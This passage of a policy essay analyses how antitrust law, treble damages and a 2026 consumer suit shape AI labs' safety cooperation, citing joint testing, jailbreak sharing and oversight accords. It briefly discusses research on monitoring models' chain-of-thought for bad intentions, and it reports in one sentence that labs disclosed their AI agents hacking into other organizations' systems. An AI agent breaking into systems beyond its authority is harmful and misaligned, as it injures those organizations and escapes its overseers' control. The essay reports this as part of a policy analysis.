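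Some companies try to prevent class actions by requiring customers to arbitrate disputes individually. The Supreme Court enforced such a clause in *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), even though proving each antitrust claim would have cost more than the plaintiff could recover.

Members of an unlawful agreement are also jointly and severally liable, which means a plaintiff can make any one of them pay for the whole loss, including losses by the other members' customers. A bakery that sold one loaf in ten might have to pay for the loss on all ten. This also makes an arbitration clause less protective. A lab's clause binds its own subscribers, but another lab's subscribers never accepted it and could sue the first lab over the same agreement.

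A company that pays all the damages for an antitrust conspiracy can't make the other participants pay a share. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a construction firm had accused Texas Industries of conspiring with unnamed rivals to fix the price of concrete around New Orleans. Texas Industries identified the rivals and asked the court to make them contribute if it lost. The Supreme Court unanimously refused. It found no right to contribution in the antitrust statutes, and reasoned that Congress meant treble damages to punish and deter, "not to ameliorate the liability of wrongdoers". Congress could create that right but hasn't.

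Defendants can limit the effect of this rule by contract. Once a case has begun, they often agree to divide any judgment according to their market shares. Labs could in theory sign such a contract before they started to cooperate, but a plaintiff could use it against them by showing a jury that they had planned how to split the damages.

State law lets more people sue. Under *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977), generally only people who bought directly from a party to the agreement can claim federal damages. Someone who pays for a travel app built on Claude buys from the app's maker, not from Anthropic. But California and many other states let indirect buyers sue under state law, and the Supreme Court held in *California v. ARC America* (1989) that federal law doesn't prevent this. A single agreement could lead to a federal class action by subscribers, several state-law class actions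 by indirect buyers, and claims by state attorneys general, who can also seek treble damages for their residents.

Congress has limited damages to the plaintiff's actual losses in suits over some joint ventures that notify the government in advance, but a pause agreement probably wouldn't qualify for that limit.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose four labs agree to delay their next models, and together they have 40 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. These numbers, and the others in the example, are invented. The subscribers pay

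$$40{,}000{,}000 \times \$20 \times 12 = \$9.6 \text{ billion a year}$$

A jury decides that the agreement was illegal and that it made a year's subscription worth 5 percent less than it would have been under competition. Subscribers' total loss is $480 million, which the judge trebles to $1.44 billion. Each subscriber lost only $12, so probably no one would have sued without a class action.

If one lab had settled before the trial for $100 million, each of the other three would be liable for $1.34 billion, because courts generally subtract a settlement after trebling the damages. (If they subtracted it before trebling, the figure would be $1.14 billion.) The plaintiffs can collect this amount only once, but they can choose which labs to collect it from. A lab with a tenth of the subscribers could therefore have to pay the full $1.34 billion, about 28 times the $48 million its own customers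 lost.

The lab that settled paid about 7 percent of the trebled damages, even if it had the most subscribers. Its rivals must now cover almost all the rest, so each has a strong reason to settle before the others do. Plaintiffs' lawyers can use this pressure even when their case is fairly weak.

A company deciding whether to join the agreement would also consider how likely it is to lose a lawsuit. The table assumes that a full defense costs $30 million and shows what a company should expect to pay if it fights to the end and has to cover the whole $1.34 billion when it loses. The plaintiffs' legal fees would be extra.

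| Chance of losing | Expected damages | Expected damages plus defense |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $13.4 million | $43.4 million |
| 5% | $67 million | $97 million |
| 20% | $268 million | $298 million |

If the chance of losing is below about 2.2 percent, the lab should expect to spend more on lawyers than on damages. For a project that is very probably lawful, the main cost is therefore defending the suit, and the lab doesn't recover that money if it wins.

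The largest developers could afford any of these sums. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported more than $400 billion in revenue for 2025 and about $91 billion in capital spending. The full $1.34 billion is a little more than one day of that revenue, or five days of that spending. It is about 0.14% of investors' $965 billion valuation of Anthropic in 2026.

Anthropic has agreed to pay a bill of this size. It settled a copyright class action over its use of books from pirated libraries for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work, according to *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing the authors and publishers. Anthropic still became the most valuable AI lab after the settlement.

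An effective slowdown could cost much more than the amount in the example. If the agreement lasted two years and cut the value of a subscription by 15 percent, the trebled damages would be $8.64 billion. Claims from business customers, which the example leaves out, could add billions more. Damages rise with the length and severity of the slowdown, so the agreement that slowed AI the most would expose the labs to the largest claims.

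Joint testing carries much less of this risk, because customers would struggle to show that they had lost anything, and without a loss there would be no damages to treble. They could still sue, and the labs would have to pay lawyers to get the case dismissed.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four consumers sued in September 2026 to win damages for slower AI progress. They filed the case, *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, live in Florida and California. They want to represent a nationwide class of paid subscribers.

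The plaintiffs make a single claim, under Section 1, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly restrains both output and quality (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want treble damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

The plaintiffs argue that companies sell subscriptions partly on the promise of steady improvement, so a customer who pays the same price for slower improvement gets less than competition would have provided. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". None of them says that subscription prices rose.

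Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, told Huamani that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control safety. The plaintiffs accept that the labs may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, but they object to the labs making the decision among themselves.

To prove an agreement, the plaintiffs rely mainly on the public endorsements of Amodei's September essay. Hassabis, for example, connected the essay to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier. The plaintiffs also allege some private coordination. According to Levine, they say company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July, and they cite OpenAI's confirmation of its work with Anthropic and Google.

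Stan reports that the plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver against the companies, under the heading "consciousness of antitrust risk". They point out that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption, and that no agency ordered the companies to coordinate.

This argument is weaker than it sounds. Amodei's request for permission doesn't show that the labs had already made an agreement, and it is at least as consistent with one they hoped to make later. Knowing that a plan is legally risky also doesn't make it illegal. But the plaintiffs can still show a jury the request, which gives the next executive a reason to ask for permission privately or not at all.

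The plaintiffs' biggest difficulty is proving that the companies made a deal rather than just shared an opinion, because the public statements contain no capability limit, release date or penalty. The companies can also argue that much of the evidence is appeals to the government, which antitrust law generally protects under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). That protection would cover the July letter asking for government help, but not a private promise to slow down.

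The case against SpaceXAI looks especially weak. OpenAI confirmed work with Anthropic and Google, and the executives who signed the July statement came from those three companies. The public evidence against SpaceXAI is mostly Musk's three-word post endorsing the essay.

Even if the companies did agree, the plaintiffs may not have lost anything yet. They concede in their complaint that development takes months and that the effect of a September agreement hasn't reached the products, but they argue that the agreement has already changed what the companies have reason to invest in and release. That argument helps their request for an injunction more than their claim for damages, because Section 16 of the Clayton Act allows an injunction against a threatened loss, while damages require a loss that has already happened. Every impressive new model that a defendant releases will make such a loss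 harder to prove.

To calculate damages, the plaintiffs would then need an economist to estimate how good Claude would have been on a given date without the agreement, and how much less the actual version was worth. A subscriber who uses Claude to plan dinners might not notice a six-month delay, while a programmer might have paid hundreds of dollars to avoid it. The labs would cite such differences to oppose class certification, and could also argue that a safer model is worth more to many customers.

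Under *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), once plaintiffs prove that a violation injured them, a jury may reasonably estimate the damages, because the wrongdoer shouldn't benefit from uncertainty it created. But the estimate must cover only the harm from the violation they prove. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a class of cable subscribers because their damages model also counted the effects of conduct that was no longer part of the case.

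Other suits against AI companies have had mixed results. ChatGPT Plus subscribers sued Microsoft, alleging that its secret agreement with OpenAI inflated prices. Microsoft argued that their injury was indirect and speculative (Amy Miller, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*, 2026). The judge dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The *Buist* plaintiffs have an advantage because they directly pay the alleged members of the agreement in their case.

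Competitors can also be dangerous plaintiffs. Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI are seeking billions of dollars from Apple and OpenAI, which they accuse of conspiring to limit competition in AI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss the case in November 2025 and gave no reasons in his written order. Without those reasons, lawyers can't learn much from the ruling about OpenAI's chances in the next case.

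By October 3, 2026, the plaintiffs in *Buist* had served all four companies, none of which had responded. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court scheduled the first case conference for December 23. Defendants in such cases usually respond first with a motion to dismiss, which would test whether the public statements are enough to suggest an agreement. If the plaintiffs defeat that motion, they can demand internal emails and meeting notes, which would be far better evidence of what the companies agreed than anything now public.

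### Whether private suits deter too much or too little

Trebling makes sense for conspiracies that are hard to discover. In *Optimal Sanctions for Antitrust Violations* (1983), the legal economist William Landes argued that the ideal penalty equals the net harm to others divided by the chance that the violator has to pay:

$$F = \frac{H}{p}$$

If plaintiffs catch only one cartel in three, each cartel they catch should pay three times the harm it did. Otherwise price-fixing would be profitable on average.

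In practice, cartels pay much less than that. In *Not Treble Damages*, John Connor and Robert Lande (2015) looked for every completed private case in the United States against a cartel discovered between 1990 and mid-2014. They found enough information on 71 cartels to compare what customers recovered with estimates of what they had overpaid. Customers recovered at least the estimated overpayment in only 14 cases, and more than double it in only seven. In 12 cases they recovered less than a tenth of it.

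The median recovery was 37 percent of the loss. The average was 66 percent when Connor and Lande counted every cartel equally, but only 19 percent when they weighted cartels by sales, because the largest cartels tended to repay a smaller share. In the invented example, 37 percent of the $480 million loss would be about $178 million for all four labs together. That is roughly an eighth of the trebled $1.44 billion, the worst case a lawyer might warn the board about.

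The study relies on uncertain estimates of cartel overcharges, and Lande has long argued for strong private enforcement. A low settlement may also mean that the plaintiffs had a weak case, not that the cartel paid too little. But the estimates would have to be badly wrong for the typical recovery to be close to treble damages.

In an earlier article, *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* (2012), Connor and Lande also counted fines and prison terms. They concluded that total American penalties were only 9 to 21 percent of what was needed to deter cartels properly.

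Daniel Crane doubts for a different reason that private suits deter well. In *Optimizing Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2010), he argued that they take so long that the managers who planned a violation have usually left by the time the company pays. His argument is weaker for the AI labs, where several founders are still in charge and may own large stakes.

These findings are about cartels, most of them secret, and may not apply to a safety agreement that its members announce. A public agreement is much more likely to be discovered. If courts treated it as illegal and customers were nearly certain to sue and win, Landes's formula implies that single damages would be about enough to deter it and treble damages would be too much.

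Uncertainty about the law can also make companies too cautious. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that when companies can't predict exactly what a court will find illegal, they may take more precautions than the law requires, because each one reduces the chance of liability. They also found that companies may take too much risk if violators often escape punishment. A visible agreement that could lead to treble damages and has no clear precedent is closer to the conditions that produce too much caution.

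The Supreme Court also warned in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that the cost of handing over documents would push defendants "to settle even anemic cases". Partly for that reason, it required plaintiffs to allege more facts at the start, so companies are now somewhat better protected than they were before the ruling.

Private suits probably don't deter secret price-fixing enough. We don't know whether they also discourage too much lawful safety work, because researchers can count settlements but not the projects that companies abandoned for fear of being sued.

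### Why a general counsel may refuse an affordable risk

If a company's general counsel, its chief lawyer, thinks an agreement is plainly illegal, the expected damages hardly matter. Professional rules forbid lawyers to help a client commit what they know is a crime, and a violation of Section 1 is a felony. Directors of a Delaware corporation also breach their duties if they knowingly make the company break the law, even when they expect the company to profit. A pact that a court would probably condemn under the per se rule comes close to this situation, so a lab couldn't just sign it and budget for the lawsuit.

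Expected damages matter more when the law is unclear, but the probabilities in the table are then little better than guesses. One careful lawyer might put the chance of losing at 1 percent and another at 20 percent, which changes the expected damages by a factor of 20. A general counsel who can't tell which estimate is right may plan for the higher one.

She also can't control the other labs. Her engineers may follow every rule, but if an engineer at a rival writes in an email that the group should "keep releases orderly", plaintiffs may be able to use it against all the members. Joint and several liability could then make her company pay for an agreement it thought was about testing.

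Insurance may not help much, because many corporate policies exclude or limit antitrust claims. A settlement may not end the litigation either, because class members who opt out can sue on their own. Writers who opted out of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement sued in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025).

Antitrust plaintiffs can also sue individuals who took part in a violation. Executives have already faced such claims in copyright law. In Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), a copyright case against Anthropic, music publishers allege that Amodei and another executive are personally liable for the company's use of pirated works. Executives who would risk a day of the company's revenue may be less willing to risk their own assets.

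This makes refusal understandable, but the labs take large legal risks when they want something enough. They trained their models on copyrighted books while the law was unsettled, and the December 2025 suit accused six AI companies of using pirated copies. Copyright damages can also be enormous, because the law allows a fixed sum for every work.

Labs may have become more careful since then because they have more to lose, and training on books is easier to defend, as fair use, than a pact among rivals to hold back their products. Still, the comparison suggests that legal risk alone rarely determines what a lab does. A company will accept some risk for data it needs to build its product, but may refuse a much smaller risk for a joint safety test that mostly benefits other people. The risk of a lawsuit may be the deciding factor in refusing the test, but only because the company had so little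 to gain from it.

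## What AI developers have and have not coordinated on

AI companies made their first joint safety promises in 2023, three years before Amodei asked for a waiver, and have made many more since. Most concern what each company does on its own. Rivals have exchanged something with one another in only a handful of publicly known projects. The projects they chose and those they avoided are better evidence of antitrust law's effect than their executives' statements.

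### From the 2023 promises to the Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test their models before release, protect them from theft, and share information about risks with governments and one another. The law firm A&O Shearman noted at the time that neither side suggested the commitments had the force of law.

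A company can test and protect its own models without dealing with a rival. Even so, most of the companies later published little about how they protected their models' weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a model. Section 1 of the Sherman Act can't explain why they published so little, but security might, since describing their protections could help thieves.

Sharing information with rivals took more organization. After the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, according to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Amazon and Meta joined later. The founders told the Forum to build a secure way to share safety information, but the members didn't sign an agreement to share it until March 2025, 20 months after the launch. The Forum spent about a year working with the members' experts and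 lawyers to decide what they could share and to set up legal protections, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. One would expect a workaround that took this much effort from companies whose legal worries were real.

The timing is harder to reconcile with the view that legal uncertainty prevents cooperation. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024, and the six members signed about three months later. If cooperation had depended on those guidelines, the companies would probably have hesitated. But most of the negotiating was over by then, and the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which covers the most similar kind of sharing, was still in force.

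The members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum has also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, such as a question about a virus that could come from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. It doesn't publish how much the members share, so outsiders can't tell whether they exchange information often or only occasionally.

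Members do not have to share information, but the agreement restricts how recipients may use it. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. If Google learned that a rival's unreleased model was unusually good at hacking, it could use the warning to improve its own defenses, but not to choose a launch date. A restriction like this addresses much of the antitrust concern about sharing information on capabilities.

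The same paper warns that companies share less when they fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". Competitive disadvantage is a commercial obstacle, and the Forum mentions it even though its members would benefit from legal protection.

### Two joint projects in 2025

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and in August they published the results. Anthropic tested models such as GPT-4o and o3, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Felstead notes that all of these models were already public. Each lab switched off some of its outer safeguards so that the other could see how the models behaved without them.

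The exercise had drawbacks for both companies. Anthropic reported, for example, that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, a finding that could have hurt OpenAI's sales. But neither lab had to show the other an unreleased product, and the project left them with no further obligations, including any to act on the results.

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also worked with academics and outside safety groups on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues. Many AI models work through a problem in words before they answer, and another program can read those words for signs of bad intentions. Korbak and colleagues warned that new training methods could make the words less revealing or eliminate them. They recommended that developers measure how easy their models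 are to monitor, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

The researchers exchanged ideas and then published them, which carries about as little antitrust risk as joint work can. Their recommendations don't bind their employers. A promise among the labs to keep their models' reasoning readable would carry more risk, because competitors would be agreeing on how to design their products. Keeping that promise could also be expensive if models that reason in an unreadable form are cheaper or more capable. The labs have not announced any such promise.

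### Project Glasswing and the talks of summer 2026

Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, involved far more companies but required little of them as AI developers. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of security flaws in a single day, and Anthropic's partners could use it only to find and fix such flaws, according to Singh. That condition doesn't limit what Google, the leading rival developer among the partners, builds or sells, only how it uses Mythos.

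Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned by selling Mythos to the public that spring, while its partners sacrificed almost nothing and were able to fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began talking about safety that summer. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported that companies had privately discussed creating a new safety body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* relies on unnamed sources and describes a standards body that the three companies want to set up without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

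The plan does not yet bind anyone. But a standards body run by three leading competitors carries more legal risk than an exchange of jailbreaks, particularly if the founders keep control of the votes. The three companies were working on the plan without a waiver, so antitrust law had not stopped them from planning common standards, though it may have limited what they were willing to discuss.

### The White House accord

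On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, which now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should establish:

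1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and guard against the model breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

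A company can do everything on this list without speaking to a competitor. The accord also has one joint element, a promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. All four defendants in *Buist* made that promise 11 days after the consumers sued them over an alleged agreement. Fear of a lawsuit evidently didn't keep them from agreeing to meet, though the White House's involvement probably reassured them, and discussing standards is legally safer than discussing the pace of development.

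The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally" binding and stressed that the industry would police itself, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, answered that social media companies had made a similar offer a decade earlier and then caused "innumerable harms".

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor, and announce how it plans to put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the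 same date.

These are modest promises. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that they set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could meet every December deadline by assigning some staff, signing a contract and publishing a plan. None of the four layers lets an auditor stop a release or limits how fast a company develops its next model.

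Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had criticized the exemption request in September, attended the December meeting as a vice chair of the task force. His presence wouldn't stop a customer from suing, but it suggests that he isn't suspicious of all joint work on safety.

Antitrust law had not loosened before the companies signed the accord, but political pressure on them had grown. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other organizations' systems, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 55 percent of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. This is some evidence that the companies' willingness to make joint promises depends more on political pressure than on legal permission, at least when the promises require little of them.

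### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems. The signatories also promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents.

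Only one of these promises, the shared alerts, requires companies to exchange anything. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. Mistral's signature also suggests that the Call demands little of companies, since Mistral had opposed the slowdown that American labs wanted and probably would not have signed a document that held it back.

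Google and Meta didn't sign. Fear of antitrust law probably wasn't the reason, because both had already promised in Washington to meet regularly with their rivals. Google also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that came out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft among the other signatories in December 2026.

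### What the labs have not done

As of early December 2026, no two frontier labs appear to have announced a joint test of models that neither had released. Glasswing came closest. Through it, Google received access to Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model, but used it to examine Google's own software rather than to test whether Mythos was safe.

Labs may have less need for joint tests than they did in 2025. President Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land. A lab that wants a second opinion can now get one from the government or a private evaluator without showing a competitor its next product. The absence of joint tests could therefore be due to legal caution, commercial secrecy, or the availability of a better option.

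The labs also have no shared threshold for stopping. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. But each company sets its own threshold. Suppose OpenAI decides that a model is too dangerous once it can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, while Google waits until it can guide a beginner through making and spreading one. OpenAI might have to stop while Google carried on, and both would have kept the Seoul promise. Neither the White House accord nor the Paris Call solves this problem.

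The labs also haven't announced any limit on the pace of AI development, although the leaders of several labs endorsed the idea in September. The consumers in *Buist* allege that such a limit exists but haven't proved it.

Labs also don't appear to have coordinated on some smaller projects. Felstead lists pooling computing power as one way labs could cooperate, so that a lab short of hardware wouldn't have to skimp on safety tests, but there is no public sign of a shared pool. The Frontier Model Forum's director testified that its members had not discussed joint countermeasures against distillation either.

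### Legal risk against commercial cost

The table sorts these projects by legal risk and commercial cost to the companies. The ratings are rough and relative to the other projects on the list. Glasswing, for example, carries more legal risk than a joint research paper but far less than a pause.

| | Lower commercial cost | Higher commercial cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower legal risk | Sharing jailbreaks and threats (done). Testing each other's public models (done in 2025). Joint research papers (done). Internal safety teams and outside auditors (promised). | Withholding a model alone (done by Anthropic with Mythos, in part). Giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's (begun at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI). Pooling computing power for safety tests (no public sign). Letting an auditor stop a release (not in the accord). |
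| Higher legal risk | Project Glasswing's closed membership (done). A standards body run by three leading labs (planned). Joint countermeasures against distillation (not discussed, according to the testimony). A joint promise never to sell a model that helps design pathogens (no public sign). | Testing each other's unreleased models (no public sign). Shared thresholds for stopping (none). Limits on pace (none announced). |

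AI companies have done or promised all the safety cooperation that is inexpensive and legally safe, but none that is both expensive and legally risky. This pattern is consistent with antitrust law preventing cooperation and with companies using the law as an excuse.

Legally safe projects that could hurt a lab's business are better evidence of whether antitrust law is the main obstacle. If it were, the labs should be doing many of them, and they have done some. Anthropic kept Mythos off the general market when it could have sold it. It has also let outside evaluators into its offices, where they may learn things useful to a competitor.

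But the rest of that cell is mostly empty. Courts would probably treat a shared pool of computing power for safety tests as joint research and judge it under the rule of reason. Lawyers could draft the contracts, since Anthropic already rents computing power from Google for its ordinary business. The more likely obstacle is that a chip running a safety test for a rival can't train the owner's next model or serve a paying customer. Safety researchers may also be short of good ideas rather than chips, in which case a pool would achieve little.

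Giving an auditor the power to stop a release would be an even bigger concession. Any of the six signatories could do this without asking a competitor, and the accord would have been a natural place to promise it. Instead, the companies promised reports to the board, which leaves the decision with people who answer to shareholders.

This evidence favors the commercial explanation, but a lab that refuses to make a sacrifice alone, because it expects rivals to overtake it, may still be willing to make the same sacrifice together with them. The evidence about an auditor's veto is weaker for this reason, since a lab that accepted one could fall behind rivals that did not. The shared pool is a fairer test because all its members would contribute.

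The evidence from projects that cost little but carry legal risk is mixed. The labs have avoided the subject of joint countermeasures against distillation, even though these would save them money, and this is the best evidence in the record that antitrust law matters. Suppose a legislator roughly estimates a 90 percent chance that the labs would avoid the subject if they feared the law, and a 30 percent chance if they didn't. Their avoidance is then three times as likely if the law is a real constraint. If she started at even odds, she should now put the chance of a real constraint at 75 percent, at least for this kind of project.

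Companies did press on with Glasswing and the planned standards body, though both carry some legal risk. Both also benefit the companies. Glasswing's partners got safer software, and labs that write their own standards may avoid stricter government ones.

These cases probably differ in what the companies would decide together. If the labs jointly cut off customers they suspected of copying their models, they would be choosing together whom to serve. Competitors who discuss security flaws or test methods still choose their own customers and products. So antitrust law seems to be a real obstacle when rivals would have to make a joint business decision, even an inexpensive one, and a minor obstacle when they only need to talk.

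The lack of a joint promise about pathogens adds little to this. Leading labs already try to stop their models from helping people make biological weapons, so a joint promise might change only the legal risk. A lawyer could reasonably advise against making one, and sensible safety researchers might not think it was needed.

### Cooperation that the public cannot see

The labs may be cooperating more than the table suggests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been in talks for weeks before OpenAI confirmed them. Employees of different labs also know one another, so a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a rival's model can call a friend there.

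There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A list of working jailbreaks is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so the Frontier Model Forum has good reason not to publish one. The consumers' lawsuit has also given the companies a legal reason to say less, so fewer joint announcements in 2027 wouldn't prove that they were cooperating less.

If two labs had quietly tested each other's unreleased models, both antitrust law and commercial secrecy would look like weaker barriers than the table suggests. Antitrust law would look like a stronger barrier if lawyers had stopped projects before anyone outside heard of them. The public knows about the undiscussed countermeasures only because the Forum's director mentioned them in testimony, and there may be similar cases that no one has testified about.

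## Whether past antitrust protections led rivals to cooperate more

Congress hasn't loosened antitrust law for AI developers, so their behavior so far can't show how they would act if it did. The closest thing to a test is how companies in other situations behaved after Congress loosened the law for them. It is hard to tell how much the change in law affected their behavior, because legislators tend to grant such protection when companies already have a pressing reason to cooperate, and often when the government is about to help pay for the cooperation.

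### Joint research after 1984

In the early 1980s, many members of Congress feared that the United States was losing its lead in technology. According to a November 1983 House report, the country's share of the world's technology had fallen from about 75 percent to about 50 percent in a decade. Supporters of joint research argued that it would help, but that the threat of antitrust suits was discouraging it. Congress responded with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Wright, in *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, describes the act as the first congressional statement of how antitrust law treats joint research ventures. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993, renaming it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and to organizations that develop standards in 2004.

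Besides rule-of-reason treatment, the act lets a research venture recover its legal fees if it defeats a baseless suit, and it can limit a winning plaintiff to actual rather than treble damages. According to the Department of Justice, only the limit on damages requires a filing. To get that limit, the venture has to notify the Department and the FTC, and the Department then has to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal.

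Suppose two AI labs want to develop a common test of whether a model can hack into a bank. To limit the damages they could face in an antitrust suit, they would tell the agencies who they are and describe the project's nature and aims, but they wouldn't have to publish the test. If a third lab joined, they would have to file again within 90 days to keep this protection, according to the chapter on the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* in the Antitrust Division's manual. The protection covers only what the labs disclosed, so if they also used their meetings to agree on launch dates, customers could still sue over that agreement for treble damages.

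The 2004 extension protects standards organizations but not the companies that take part in them. A lab that helped write a safety standard could still face treble damages even if the organization had filed.

Companies used the act. In the first few years, the Department published notices of about five new ventures a month. The annual number then rose almost every year until 1995 and fell steeply over the next five years. Companies had the same protections in 2000 as in 1995, so the decline is evidence against the view that the law determines how much rivals cooperate.

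Link, Paton and Siegel (2001), in *An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity*, tried to explain the rise and fall using monthly filings from March 1985 to the end of 1998. In simplified form, their model is

$$\ln \lambda = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 D + \beta_3 B + \beta_4 M$$

Here λ is the expected number of filings in a month, *T* is the US trade balance in advanced technology, *D* is the share of industry's research spending that goes to development, *B* is industrial production, and *M* is the number of mergers. The model also accounts for two periods when government offices were disrupted.

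A one-unit improvement in the trade balance went with about 4 percent fewer filings (β₁ = −0.040). Companies apparently cooperated more when foreign competitors were doing well. There were also fewer filings when there were more mergers, perhaps because a company that buys its research partner no longer needs a joint venture.

The equation has no variable for the 1984 act, because the act was in force during every month studied. The model can therefore help explain why filings changed from year to year, but we can't use it to estimate how many of the ventures would have existed without the act.

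Link and colleagues also looked for a point at which the relationship between filings and the other variables changed. They let the data choose the date instead of picking one in advance, and found a single break, in December 1991. They had three candidates for the cause:

- Commerce Department grants to companies for early-stage research, through the Advanced Technology Program, which made its first awards in March 1991
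- the election in November 1992 of President Clinton, who might have been expected to enforce antitrust law more strictly
- the extension of the act to joint production in 1993

Only the grants came before the break, so Link and colleagues concluded that the grants had probably caused it. The program's budget later fell from $512 million in 1995 to $212 million in 1998. Over roughly the same period, American companies' share of the world high-technology market rose from 29.2 to 37.5 percent. Link and colleagues thought these two changes might explain why filings fell.

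Of the legal changes in this history, the 1993 extension came closest to purely loosening the law, yet there was no detectable break in filings. That counts against the idea that antitrust was the main obstacle to joint ventures at the time. But filings kept rising for two years after the extension, so it may have had an effect too small or too gradual for the test to detect.

The case for the grants isn't conclusive either. A statistical test can suggest when a relationship changed but not why, and the researchers considered only three explanations. They also found that filings responded about eleven times as strongly to the trade balance after the change as before it. I am cautious about a change that large in only 14 years of data.

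Other support for joint research was growing too. The Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D* lists tax changes, along with the 1984 and 1993 acts, as government efforts to encourage cooperation. Fashion may also have encouraged companies to cooperate. A 1984 House report argued that foreign competitors had already learned the value of joint research, and an executive who believed this would have been more willing to try it, regardless of legal advice.

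Link and colleagues thought the act was doing one of the things Congress intended, which was to let American companies respond to foreign competition by working together. On that reading, companies used the protection when they had some other reason to cooperate.

### What a filing count misses

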